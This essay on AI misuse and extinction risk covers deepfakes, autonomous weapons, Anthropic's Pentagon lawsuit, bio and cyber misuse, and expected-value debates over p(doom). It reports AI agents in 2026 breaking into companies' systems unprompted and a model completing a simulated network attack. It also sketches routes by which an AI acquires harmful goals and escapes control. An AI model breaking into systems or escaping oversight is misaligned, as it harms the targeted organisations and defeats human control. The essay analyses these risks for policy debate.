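Both sides worry about misuse. Critics of extinction warnings, including the four scientists writing in Noema, count it among the neglected problems. Swoboda and colleagues, who defend concern about extinction, describe accidents and misuse as one of two main routes to it, the other being AI that pursues its own goals. An AI wouldn't have to be superintelligent or disobey anyone to help someone make a biological weapon.

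The Noema essayists accept that misuse of fairly ordinary AI could kill very large numbers of people. They also warn that a flawed system connected to nuclear weapons could behave unexpectedly, with drastic consequences. So they disagree with Swoboda and colleagues about rogue AI much more than about misuse.

A government deciding what to do about a particular misuse needs to know whether it already harms people, whether it could grow into a catastrophe, and whose expertise can help. The answers differ for deepfakes, weapons and biological attacks.

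### Sexual deepfakes and fraud

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, produced about three million realistic sexualised images in eleven days around New Year 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and counted images of people in swimwear or underwear as well as nudes. The New York Times put the number at 1.8 million over nine days.

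Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), victims can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep "nudification" apps off their services.

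The ban also covers services that don't take enough precautions against this kind of misuse (Entrevue, *Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026), so it can apply to general chatbots as well as specialised apps. But the wording quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) refers to "intimate parts" and "sexually explicit activities", so many of the Grok images, such as those of women in bikinis, may fall outside the ban.

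Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted by Entrevue, expects the ban to make such images harder to create and to force large companies to think more about safeguards. The ban will probably do less about sites hosted outside Europe or people who run downloaded image models on home computers.

AI-assisted fraud is also common. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were deepfakes of colleagues. The FBI received more than 22,000 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of about $893 million. That is roughly 4% of all internet crime losses reported to the bureau, but victims don't always know that a voice or face was fake.

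Neither deepfakes nor fraud is likely to cause a global catastrophe, even if the number of victims grows greatly. A fake video of a leader could make a military crisis worse, but a March 2022 deepfake of President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender fooled few people. Cloned voices are more dangerous as a step in a larger attack, such as tricking a power company employee into revealing a password.

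AI researchers can improve filters and the detection of fakes. Much of the other knowledge a government needs comes from victims' organisations, fraud investigators, banks and lawyers, who know how offenders find their targets and hide the money.

### Autonomous weapons and AI-assisted targeting

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. In AI-assisted targeting, software proposes targets and a person decides whether to strike.

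In practice, the difference between a human's decision and a machine's can be small. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, based on interviews with six intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving an attack. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers were right, a human made each decision but had almost no time to think about it.

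Partly autonomous weapons are in regular use in Ukraine, where some drones steer themselves over the last stretch to a target a pilot has chosen, so jamming the radio link doesn't stop them. Fully autonomous attacks are much harder to document, because an outsider usually can't tell from the wreckage who or what chose the target. In 2021 UN experts suggested that drones in Libya might have attacked retreating fighters without an operator's control, but didn't establish that this had happened.

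The US military has confirmed using AI in its 2026 conflict with Iran and said humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. That assurance doesn't establish whether the AI helped choose targets or, if it did, how carefully anyone checked its suggestions.

Autonomous weapons could lead to much larger disasters. A dictator might be able to massacre civilians without persuading soldiers to do it, and two automated forces might escalate a clash before their commanders understood what was happening. These scenarios are speculative, but they don't depend on superintelligence. The two sides agree about the most dangerous case, nuclear weapons. The Noema essay calls for keeping autonomous AI out of the nuclear chain of command, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision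 to use nuclear weapons.

Diplomats have found it much harder to agree on other weapons. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a plan by Peru's ambassador to negotiate a draft treaty by 2028 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts landmines and blinding lasers. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a few can block what most want.

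They met in Geneva three weeks later. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "develop" an instrument instead (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Experts now have two years to draft one and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the result. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots said governments had adopted a "watered-down mandate".

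Critics of extinction warnings can hardly blame them for this outcome. Military powers that want to keep their options open are a sufficient explanation.

AI researchers can test how often a system mistakes a farmer for a fighter. Officers know how much time a person has to check a target in combat, and military lawyers know what the laws of war require of a commander who relies on the result.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

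In January 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave different reasons for the two refusals. He said mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he considered current AI too unreliable. He thought such weapons might eventually become essential to national defence and offered to help make the technology more reliable, so he was not seeking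 the kind of ban that Stop Killer Robots wants.

The government then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that could expose the military to dangers such as spying or sabotage. President Trump also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The company sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws.

On 27 August Rita Lin, the judge who is also hearing the Workday case, ruled for Anthropic. She called the government's record justifying its actions "slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that officials had wanted to punish the company for criticising them, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Days before applying the supply risk label, Defense Secretary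 Pete Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to supply its technology, which would be odd if he suspected the company of sabotage.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached a different result, voting two to one to uphold the label under a 2018 supply-chain law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, explains that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because Anthropic supported more regulation of AI.

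Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considered a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic's supporters came from both supposed camps. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy & Technology, and another from OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity. Surveillance is a present harm, but it also appears in discussions of existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues note that the philosopher Toby Ord counts a dystopia from which humanity can't recover as an existential catastrophe,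 and a dictatorship with good enough surveillance might be one.

But people who oppose the same policy can still disagree about who should decide. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed Lin's ruling. He added in Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that Americans' privacy shouldn't depend on closed-door negotiations between the military and an AI company. He wanted Congress to protect it by law.

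Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, also objected to companies setting the terms. He said in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier embedded in military systems shouldn't keep "a private veto over lawful operations". His argument is strongest where the law already sets good limits. If it is lawful to buy the location records of millions of people and analyse them with AI, removing a company's veto leaves very little protection until Congress acts.

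### Help with biological and cyber attacks

Most of the public evidence on AI and biological weapons comes from tests rather than attacks. In a 2022 study that Swoboda and colleagues cite, researchers used software for designing medicines to propose thousands of potential chemical weapons. That showed how easily someone can redirect a useful tool, but making a dangerous substance takes materials, equipment and practical skill.

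A trial published in 2026 measured practical skill. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 novices laboratory tasks related to work with viruses. It randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use AI models and 76 to a group that had only the internet. Four people in the AI group completed the main set of tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

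So few people finished that the trial couldn't have detected a moderate effect. A rough 95% range for the difference in completion rates runs from 9 percentage points lower with AI to 6 points higher, so AI could have nearly doubled the rate without the trial showing it. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

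The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists over a summer. It is much weaker evidence about models released since then, or about trained biologists who lack only one or two skills.

Official assessments express more concern. Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 30 countries support. Its February 2026 edition noted that several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The safeguards were a precaution under uncertainty, so they don't contradict the trial.

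AI-assisted cyberattacks are already happening. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, though the details come from the company itself. In the attacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026, by contrast, nobody had told the agents to break into those companies' systems.

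In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no staff trying to stop the intruder, so the result doesn't show that the model could successfully attack a well-defended company.

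A cyberattack on hospitals or a power grid could kill many people, but it is hard to see how one could cause extinction by itself. An engineered pandemic could come closer, because a pathogen can spread without further help from the attacker. Someone who cares only about present harms therefore has a reason to act on cyberattacks now, while the case for acting on biological misuse depends more on how large the disaster could be.

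AI researchers can measure what a model knows about a pathogen, but they need virologists to judge which steps would stop an amateur. They also need security engineers to judge whether real defenders would notice an intruder.

### Policies that serve both camps

People who disagree about extinction risk can still support many of the same rules on misuse. Four policies could plausibly help against both everyday crime and mass-casualty attacks.

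| Policy | Use against deepfakes, fraud and surveillance | Use against mass-casualty attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Warns banks and police about a new kind of scam | Warns governments about near misses, such as an attempt to get help with a weapon |
| Outside audits | Check whether an image generator will undress a real person | Check whether a model will help with dangerous biology or hacking |
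| Liability | Lets victims claim compensation | Gives companies a financial reason to be careful |
| Security | Protects users' conversations and personal data | Makes it harder for a hostile state to steal a model and remove its safeguards |

These policies are useful even if the risk of extinction is tiny, so a legislator can vote for them without taking a position on that risk. They also make it easier to learn who is right, because requiring companies to report every serious attempt to misuse their models would give us better evidence on how common such attempts are.

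Two people can support "incident reporting" and want different laws. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A fake nude picture of a schoolgirl falls far below that threshold, as did the theft from Arup. A reporting system designed for such disasters would help few current victims of misuse, though its supporters could accurately call it a policy both camps want.

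Liability has the opposite weakness. The threat of a lawsuit can lead a company to fix an image generator so that it doesn't have to pay victims. But no company could pay for a pandemic that killed millions, so liability gives companies too little financial reason to prevent one. Governments worried about catastrophe need rules that apply before companies release a system, and critics of extinction warnings may find those rules excessive.

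### Open models and power

The hardest disagreement is over open models, which anyone can download, modify and run. A developer can't recall an open model once people have copied it, and users can often remove its safeguards. That makes it useful to people who create sexual deepfakes, and a future open model might also help someone planning a biological attack.

Open release also has benefits. Outsiders can examine the model, small companies can build on it, and users depend less on a few large firms. Rachel Hong and her colleagues could find the personal documents in CommonPool because the collection was public.

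This dispute doesn't divide people by whether they work on safety or ethics. A campaigner against deepfakes may want to restrict open image generators for much the same reason that a biosecurity researcher wants to restrict open biology models. Someone who audits hiring software for bias may oppose both restrictions.

A sensible rule would depend on how much a model adds to what people can already do. There is little reason to stop anyone from publishing a model that sorts job applications, but a strong reason to withhold one that gives novices substantial help with a pathogen. Somebody has to run the tests and decide how much help is too much. Developers who do this can use safety as an excuse to keep out competitors, while a government may restrict the public's access and keep the most powerful tools for its own military and intelligence agencies.

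Anthropic faced a choice of this kind in April 2026, when it at first gave only selected organisations, including large technology companies, access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had similar tools. This probably reduced misuse, but it also let one company decide whose defences would improve first. A small hospital that wasn't selected had to wait for others to fix the software it used.

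## How to weigh an uncertain extinction against documented harm

Biased software has already kept sick people out of medical programmes, while an AI that kills everyone may never exist. One way to compare such harms is to multiply the damage each would do by the chance of it happening. The result is an expected value, and it supplies the main argument for putting extinction first. The argument has four premises:

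- everyone's life counts equally;
- saving twice as many lives is twice as good;
- a one-in-ten chance of saving ten lives is worth as much as saving one life for certain;
- somebody can reduce the probability of extinction by enough to beat the other uses of the money.

Suppose a government can pay for only one of two programmes. One is sure to save 100,000 lives. The other makes it less likely that AI will kill all 8 billion people now alive. They are equally good when

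8,000,000,000 × Δ*p* = 100,000,

where Δ*p* is the reduction in the probability of extinction. That gives 1 in 80,000, or 0.00125 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% therefore only has to believe that the extinction programme would bring it below 9.99875%.

This calculation leaves out future generations, so a person can accept it without being a longtermist. If they are counted, and survival would allow another 8 trillion people to live, the threshold falls to a reduction in extinction risk of about 1 in 80 million.

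Nobody can measure a reduction of 1 in 80,000 in the risk of extinction. A statistician would need about nine billion identical Earths with the programme and nine billion without it to detect the difference reliably, if each began with a 10% risk. By contrast, a vaccination campaign that saves 100,000 people shows up in the death records of one country. Someone who pays for work on extinction may never learn whether it reduced the risk by 1 in 8,000, by 1 in 8 million or not at all.

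Work meant to reduce extinction risk might increase it, for example by helping companies build powerful AI systems sooner. A project certain to cut the risk by 1 in 10,000 would save 800,000 lives in expectation. If it had a 51% chance of doing that and a 49% chance of raising the risk by the same amount, it would save only 16,000 in expectation.

Critics of extinction warnings have a measurement problem too, because most of the harms they care about are not deaths. If a wrongful refusal of medical care is a hundredth as bad as a death, preventing ten million of them does as much good as saving 100,000 lives. But that hundredth is a value judgement, and using a tenth or a thousandth instead would change the ranking.

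### How the ranking can flip

Effective altruists usually compare problems by scale, tractability and neglectedness. A problem is tractable if extra work on it achieves a lot, and neglected if few people are working on it. Extra money does more for a neglected problem because the first researchers can take the easiest tasks.

In the hypothetical cases below, a government spends another $1 billion on preventing extinction, and each doubling of the world's total spending on prevention reduces the probability of extinction by the same amount.

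| Already spent | Reduction from doubling it | Reduction from the extra $1 billion | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 700,000 | About 11,500 |

If the sure programme also costs $1 billion, it is a worse choice than the extinction programme in the top row and a better one in the other two. The starting probability of extinction could be the same in all three rows, so a high probability isn't enough to justify putting extinction first. Someone who thought catastrophe was almost certain and impossible to prevent would do more good by paying for the sure programme.

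Work on present harms can also be neglected and tractable. In New York City, for example, officials missed most potential violations of the law on hiring software, so a few more investigators might achieve a lot.

### What people estimate

The probability of extinction still matters, because no programme can remove more risk than there is. If the chance were below 1 in 80,000, even eliminating it would save fewer than 100,000 lives in expectation. Most published values of p(doom), a person's stated probability of extinction or a comparable disaster, are far higher.

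The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) is about Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade. The week Jacob Coxon resigned, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said "nobody knows how to estimate it", as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

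Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. He was one of 12 current and former laboratory employees interviewed by the nonprofit Palisade Research. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not a representative sample. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

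The widest survey is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which the research project AI Impacts published in September 2026 from answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues, and about a tenth replied. Asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe" loss of power, respondents gave a median of 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and an average of 18.3%.

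Those figures don't measure how likely researchers think extinction is, because someone who expects humanity to survive under permanent machine rule could also answer 90%. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, since their employers now publish less. Nobody knows whether the nine in ten who didn't reply were less worried than those who did.

Forecasting tournaments and panels produce lower estimates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, spent months trying to persuade one another. In 2026 the institute asked a panel about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). Panel members gave separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

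| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Next decade | Above 10% |
| Hinton, 2026 | Extinction | Next decade | 10% "not unreasonable" |
| Irving, 2026 | Extinction | None given | About 50% |
| AI researchers, 2024 survey | Extinction or similar loss of power | None given | Median 10%, middle half 1% to 25% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction | By 2100 | Median 3%, middle half 0.25% to 12% |
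| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction | By 2100 | Median 0.38%, a quarter above 1% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Over 10% of people killed | By 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

The answers depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median audience member at a public event at Harvard chose the 40% to 60% range before hearing the speakers. People who go to such an event are likely to be worried already, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question.

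Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the date for an even chance was 2098. Answers to such similar questions should not be 56 years apart. Wording had less effect on the risk question in the 2023 survey. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

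People can also repeat a number without adding evidence. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the survey's question. He thinks their answers probably echo published polls and the choices developers made in training the models. People who have read the same polls may also be echoing them.

Hanania argues in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that outsiders have no consensus to follow, because the middle half of the survey's estimates ranges from 1% to 25%. A reader replied that a 2% chance of extinction calls for much the same response as a 17% chance. That is right about looking for ways to reduce the risk, but less convincing about stopping AI development, because the losses from stopping are more likely to outweigh the benefit at 2%.

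### Whether the numbers can guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should disregard estimates like these. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways a forecaster could try to justify such an estimate to someone who doubts it.

Inductive estimates of risk rely on similar past events. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing different records might change the result by 20%. Extinction caused by AI has no such precedent. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution as comparisons, but neither helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

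Deduction uses a theory of how the event would come about. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can calculate from them how often larger ones should occur. They can also estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin world agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology will progress and how governments will respond.

That leaves subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the reasons forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament and found the same kind of speculation other people engage in. A quarter of the AI experts gave estimates at least 100 times higher than those of the least worried quarter of superforecasters.

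A forecaster's record can't settle who is right either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first was better.

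Some people suspect most estimates are too high, because those who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it and then work among others who share that belief. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. But these researchers could both expect superintelligence too soon and underestimate the chance that it goes wrong, so it isn't obvious whether the estimates are too high or too low.

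The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems are somewhat like small asteroid impacts, because investigators can count them and study their causes. But there is no known relationship between how often break-ins and catastrophes occur, so the main objection still applies.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, especially when the burden falls unevenly. If it bans open models, small companies and independent researchers lose tools they need now, because of someone else's guess about the future. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help even if the extinction risk is negligible.

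One reader of the essay replied that uncertainty affects both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and that prediction also isn't supported by past cases or a tested theory. The reader also asked whether policies should not also help if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against calculating policy from a 10% estimate of extinction risk, but their case gives a minister no grounds for assuming that the risk is close to zero.

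Low estimates can also mislead. A forecaster may give a low number because she expects governments to regulate AI in time. If ministers took her number as a reason not to regulate, the risk would be higher than she estimated.

A minister may not need a precise estimate of the risk. A risk researcher whom Gary Marcus quoted in his newsletter suggests deciding first what probability would justify a particular action. A modest research grant might be worthwhile at 1 in 10,000, while a worldwide halt might require several per cent. The evidence may show that the risk exceeds the lower threshold but not whether it exceeds the higher one.

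### How low the bar should be

Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the danger. In *Big bang, low bar*, he argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it.

Price borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency doctors test many people who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is much worse than running an unnecessary test. Criminal courts err in the other direction, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In both cases, how much evidence people need depends on how bad a mistake would be.

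His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that the seals on its rockets could fail in the cold, but managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about one in 100.

Price suggests commercial aviation as a very rough guide to the most risk anyone should accept from AI. He calculates about one serious accident per 10 million flights. A single flight isn't comparable to the whole development of AI, so this figure only gives an idea of how cautious people are when far fewer lives are at stake.

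Price's rule seems to let anyone demand attention by inventing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger promises an enormous reward in return for your wallet. If the reward is large enough, handing over the wallet has positive expected value even when the stranger is very unlikely to keep the promise. Price answers that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny and come from leading scientists. His answer relies on estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust, although they need only be roughly right.

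Price's rule is convincing for research but less so for restrictions, as the heart patient's case shows. Chest pain is enough to justify a blood test, but a surgeon needs more evidence before opening the patient's chest. Similarly, a small chance of extinction can justify safety research, outside testing and incident reports. Supporters of a long halt to AI need better evidence, because a halt would deprive people of medicines and other benefits. Price recommends working on near-term and long-term risks together.

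### Chains and alternative routes

Some sceptics think extinction is unlikely because so many things would have to happen. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, compared making a deadly virus to building with Lego without instructions. "If one piece is out of the place, the whole thing collapses," he said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*.

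Suppose extinction requires five steps. Someone builds a far more capable AI, it acquires harmful goals, it escapes control, it obtains a weapon that could kill everyone, and nobody stops it in time. If the steps are independent and each has a 50% chance, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If each has a 10% chance, the chance of all five is 1 in 100,000.

The steps are probably not independent, though. An AI clever enough to escape a well-guarded laboratory would also be better than most at obtaining a weapon and avoiding detection. If the first step has a 50% chance and each of the four later steps has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 33%.

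There may also be several routes to extinction. In Scripps News, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project imagines an AI tricking a person into making a virus, while Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests it could use an automated laboratory. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each would give a total risk of 9.6%. But if all ten need an AI that nobody can control, and the chance of that is 2%, the total risk can't exceed 2%.

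Averages can conceal this kind of uncertainty. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a forecasting essay contest, Bates allowed for large uncertainty about each step and calculated a risk of about 1.6%, but he thinks averages mislead here. For example, if there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%, the average is about 5%, although the risk is most likely tiny. The average is still the right number for calculating expected lives, but the spread shows how valuable it would be to find out which case we are in.

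Some routes to extinction look less plausible than others. Breakthrough Journal describes a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND, which found that the world has too few usable nuclear warheads to kill everyone. A nuclear war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions. RAND did consider it plausible that an AI could cause extinction by secretly producing very powerful greenhouse gases.

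Someone who counts only people now alive would consider a war that kills four billion about half as bad as extinction. A longtermist would see a much greater difference between the two, because survivors can have descendants. On either view, there is reason to prevent very large disasters even if AI could not kill everyone.

Blocking any step that all the routes to extinction share would stop every one of them, and the best place to do this may be outside AI. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, points out that whether a virus could kill everyone is a question for other sciences. Better public health would protect people from an engineered virus whether or not AI had helped design it, but it wouldn't protect them from an AI that took another route.

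### When present harms add up

Most of these scenarios end in a sudden disaster. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this risk decisive and contrasts it with accumulative risk. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms gradually weaken institutions, markets and trust until an event that a healthy society could survive causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, criminals have taken over household devices to attack power grids, and governments watch nearly everyone. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. For instance, surveillance provokes resistance, and governments respond with more surveillance.

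If Kasirzadeh is right, some work on present harms also reduces existential risk. An expected-value calculation for a privacy law would then include both protecting people from stalkers and wrongful arrest now and making a future collapse slightly less likely. Hinton separated the two kinds of risk more sharply in 2023, when he said that Timnit Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own.

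*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers limited support for putting both kinds of harm on one scale. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. Even assuming practical countermeasures were in place, they gave five of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The five included inequality and unemployment, the concentration of power, weapons, and dangerous capabilities. But "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and unemployment could cost $100 billion without bringing civilisation close to collapse.

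Accumulative risk is no easier to measure than decisive risk. Nobody knows how much distrust or surveillance a society can withstand, and nobody could show that a privacy law reduced the chance of collapse by 1 in 80,000. Kasirzadeh also accepts that not every social harm has existential implications. Mass surveillance and manipulation fit her account better than a biased hiring tool does, though using such a tool is wrong whether or not it threatens civilisation.

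### What known victims are owed

The two programmes at the start have the same expected value, but the sure programme saves 100,000 people who would otherwise die, while the extinction programme gives each of 8 billion people an extra 1 in 80,000 chance of survival.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that we should compare individual people's claims instead of adding them up. Some of his followers discount each claim by the probability of the harm. On that view, a person facing certain death has a claim 80,000 times stronger than someone whose chance of survival would improve by 1 in 80,000, no matter how many people are in the second position.

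Taken strictly, this principle would make prevention almost impossible to justify. A mining company would have to spend everything it had on rescuing one trapped miner, even if the same money could buy equipment that would save twenty others over the next decade. Nobody can yet identify those twenty, but they would still die without the equipment. An AI catastrophe would also kill the people whom the sure programme had saved.

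A better argument for present victims is that whoever wrongs people owes them a remedy. The Detroit police owed Robert Williams a remedy because they had wrongly arrested him, even if the money could have saved more lives elsewhere. The same is true of a public hospital that gives Black patients less care than equally sick White patients. Spending on AI safety doesn't excuse a government for discrimination by its own agencies.

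People worried about extinction can make a similar complaint. If Hubinger's estimate is even roughly right, a few companies are exposing everyone to a serious risk of death, including people who never agreed to it and may gain nothing from AI. An employer that exposed its workers to such a risk would wrong them even before anyone was hurt.

Both complaints call for limits on what governments and companies may do to people, whatever the expected benefits. A legislature could set aside money to enforce people's rights and use expected value to divide the rest. It would still have to decide how much to set aside, and a calculation that gives no weight to who caused a harm can't determine that amount.

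## What standing AI researchers have on policy

Governments have to decide whom to believe about extinction risk, however much weight they give it. Nobody elected AI researchers, and many of those who know the most about frontier models work for the companies that sell them. Their claim to be heard on policy therefore rests mainly on what they know, and how much they know varies a lot with the question.

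A researcher who argues for a law on extinction risk usually makes four kinds of claim. Each needs different evidence.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would show competence |
|---|---|---|
| How AI systems behave | "This model broke out of its test" | Experiments or logs that other people can check |
| What colleagues believe | "Most of my team are frightened" | Access to those colleagues, and a reason to think they are typical |
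| How likely extinction is | "The chance is 10% within ten years" | Knowledge of each step between a dangerous model and everyone's death, and a good record of forecasting |
| What governments should do | "Congress should license large models" | Knowledge of how similar laws have worked |

Being right about how a model behaves doesn't make someone right about policy. Policy also involves choosing how much freedom and money to give up for safety. Technical knowledge can inform that choice, but it doesn't give a scientist more right to make it than anyone else.

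### Coxon's claims

Jacob Coxon made all four kinds of claim within a week of leaving Anthropic in September 2026. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, wrote that Coxon was in a position to speak about some of them but that others were outside his expertise, and complained that reporters rarely make this distinction. Marcus also defended Coxon against people who had called him an entry-level employee, since Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI before joining Anthropic.

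Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, so he had good reason to know how quickly models were improving. But he also made broader claims in posts quoted by PJ Media's *AI Companies and Designers Begging the Government* (2026). He wrote, "These will soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything," and added that they would revolutionise any field overnight. A security engineer could better judge the claim about hacking, and a drug developer would know why change in her field might take longer.

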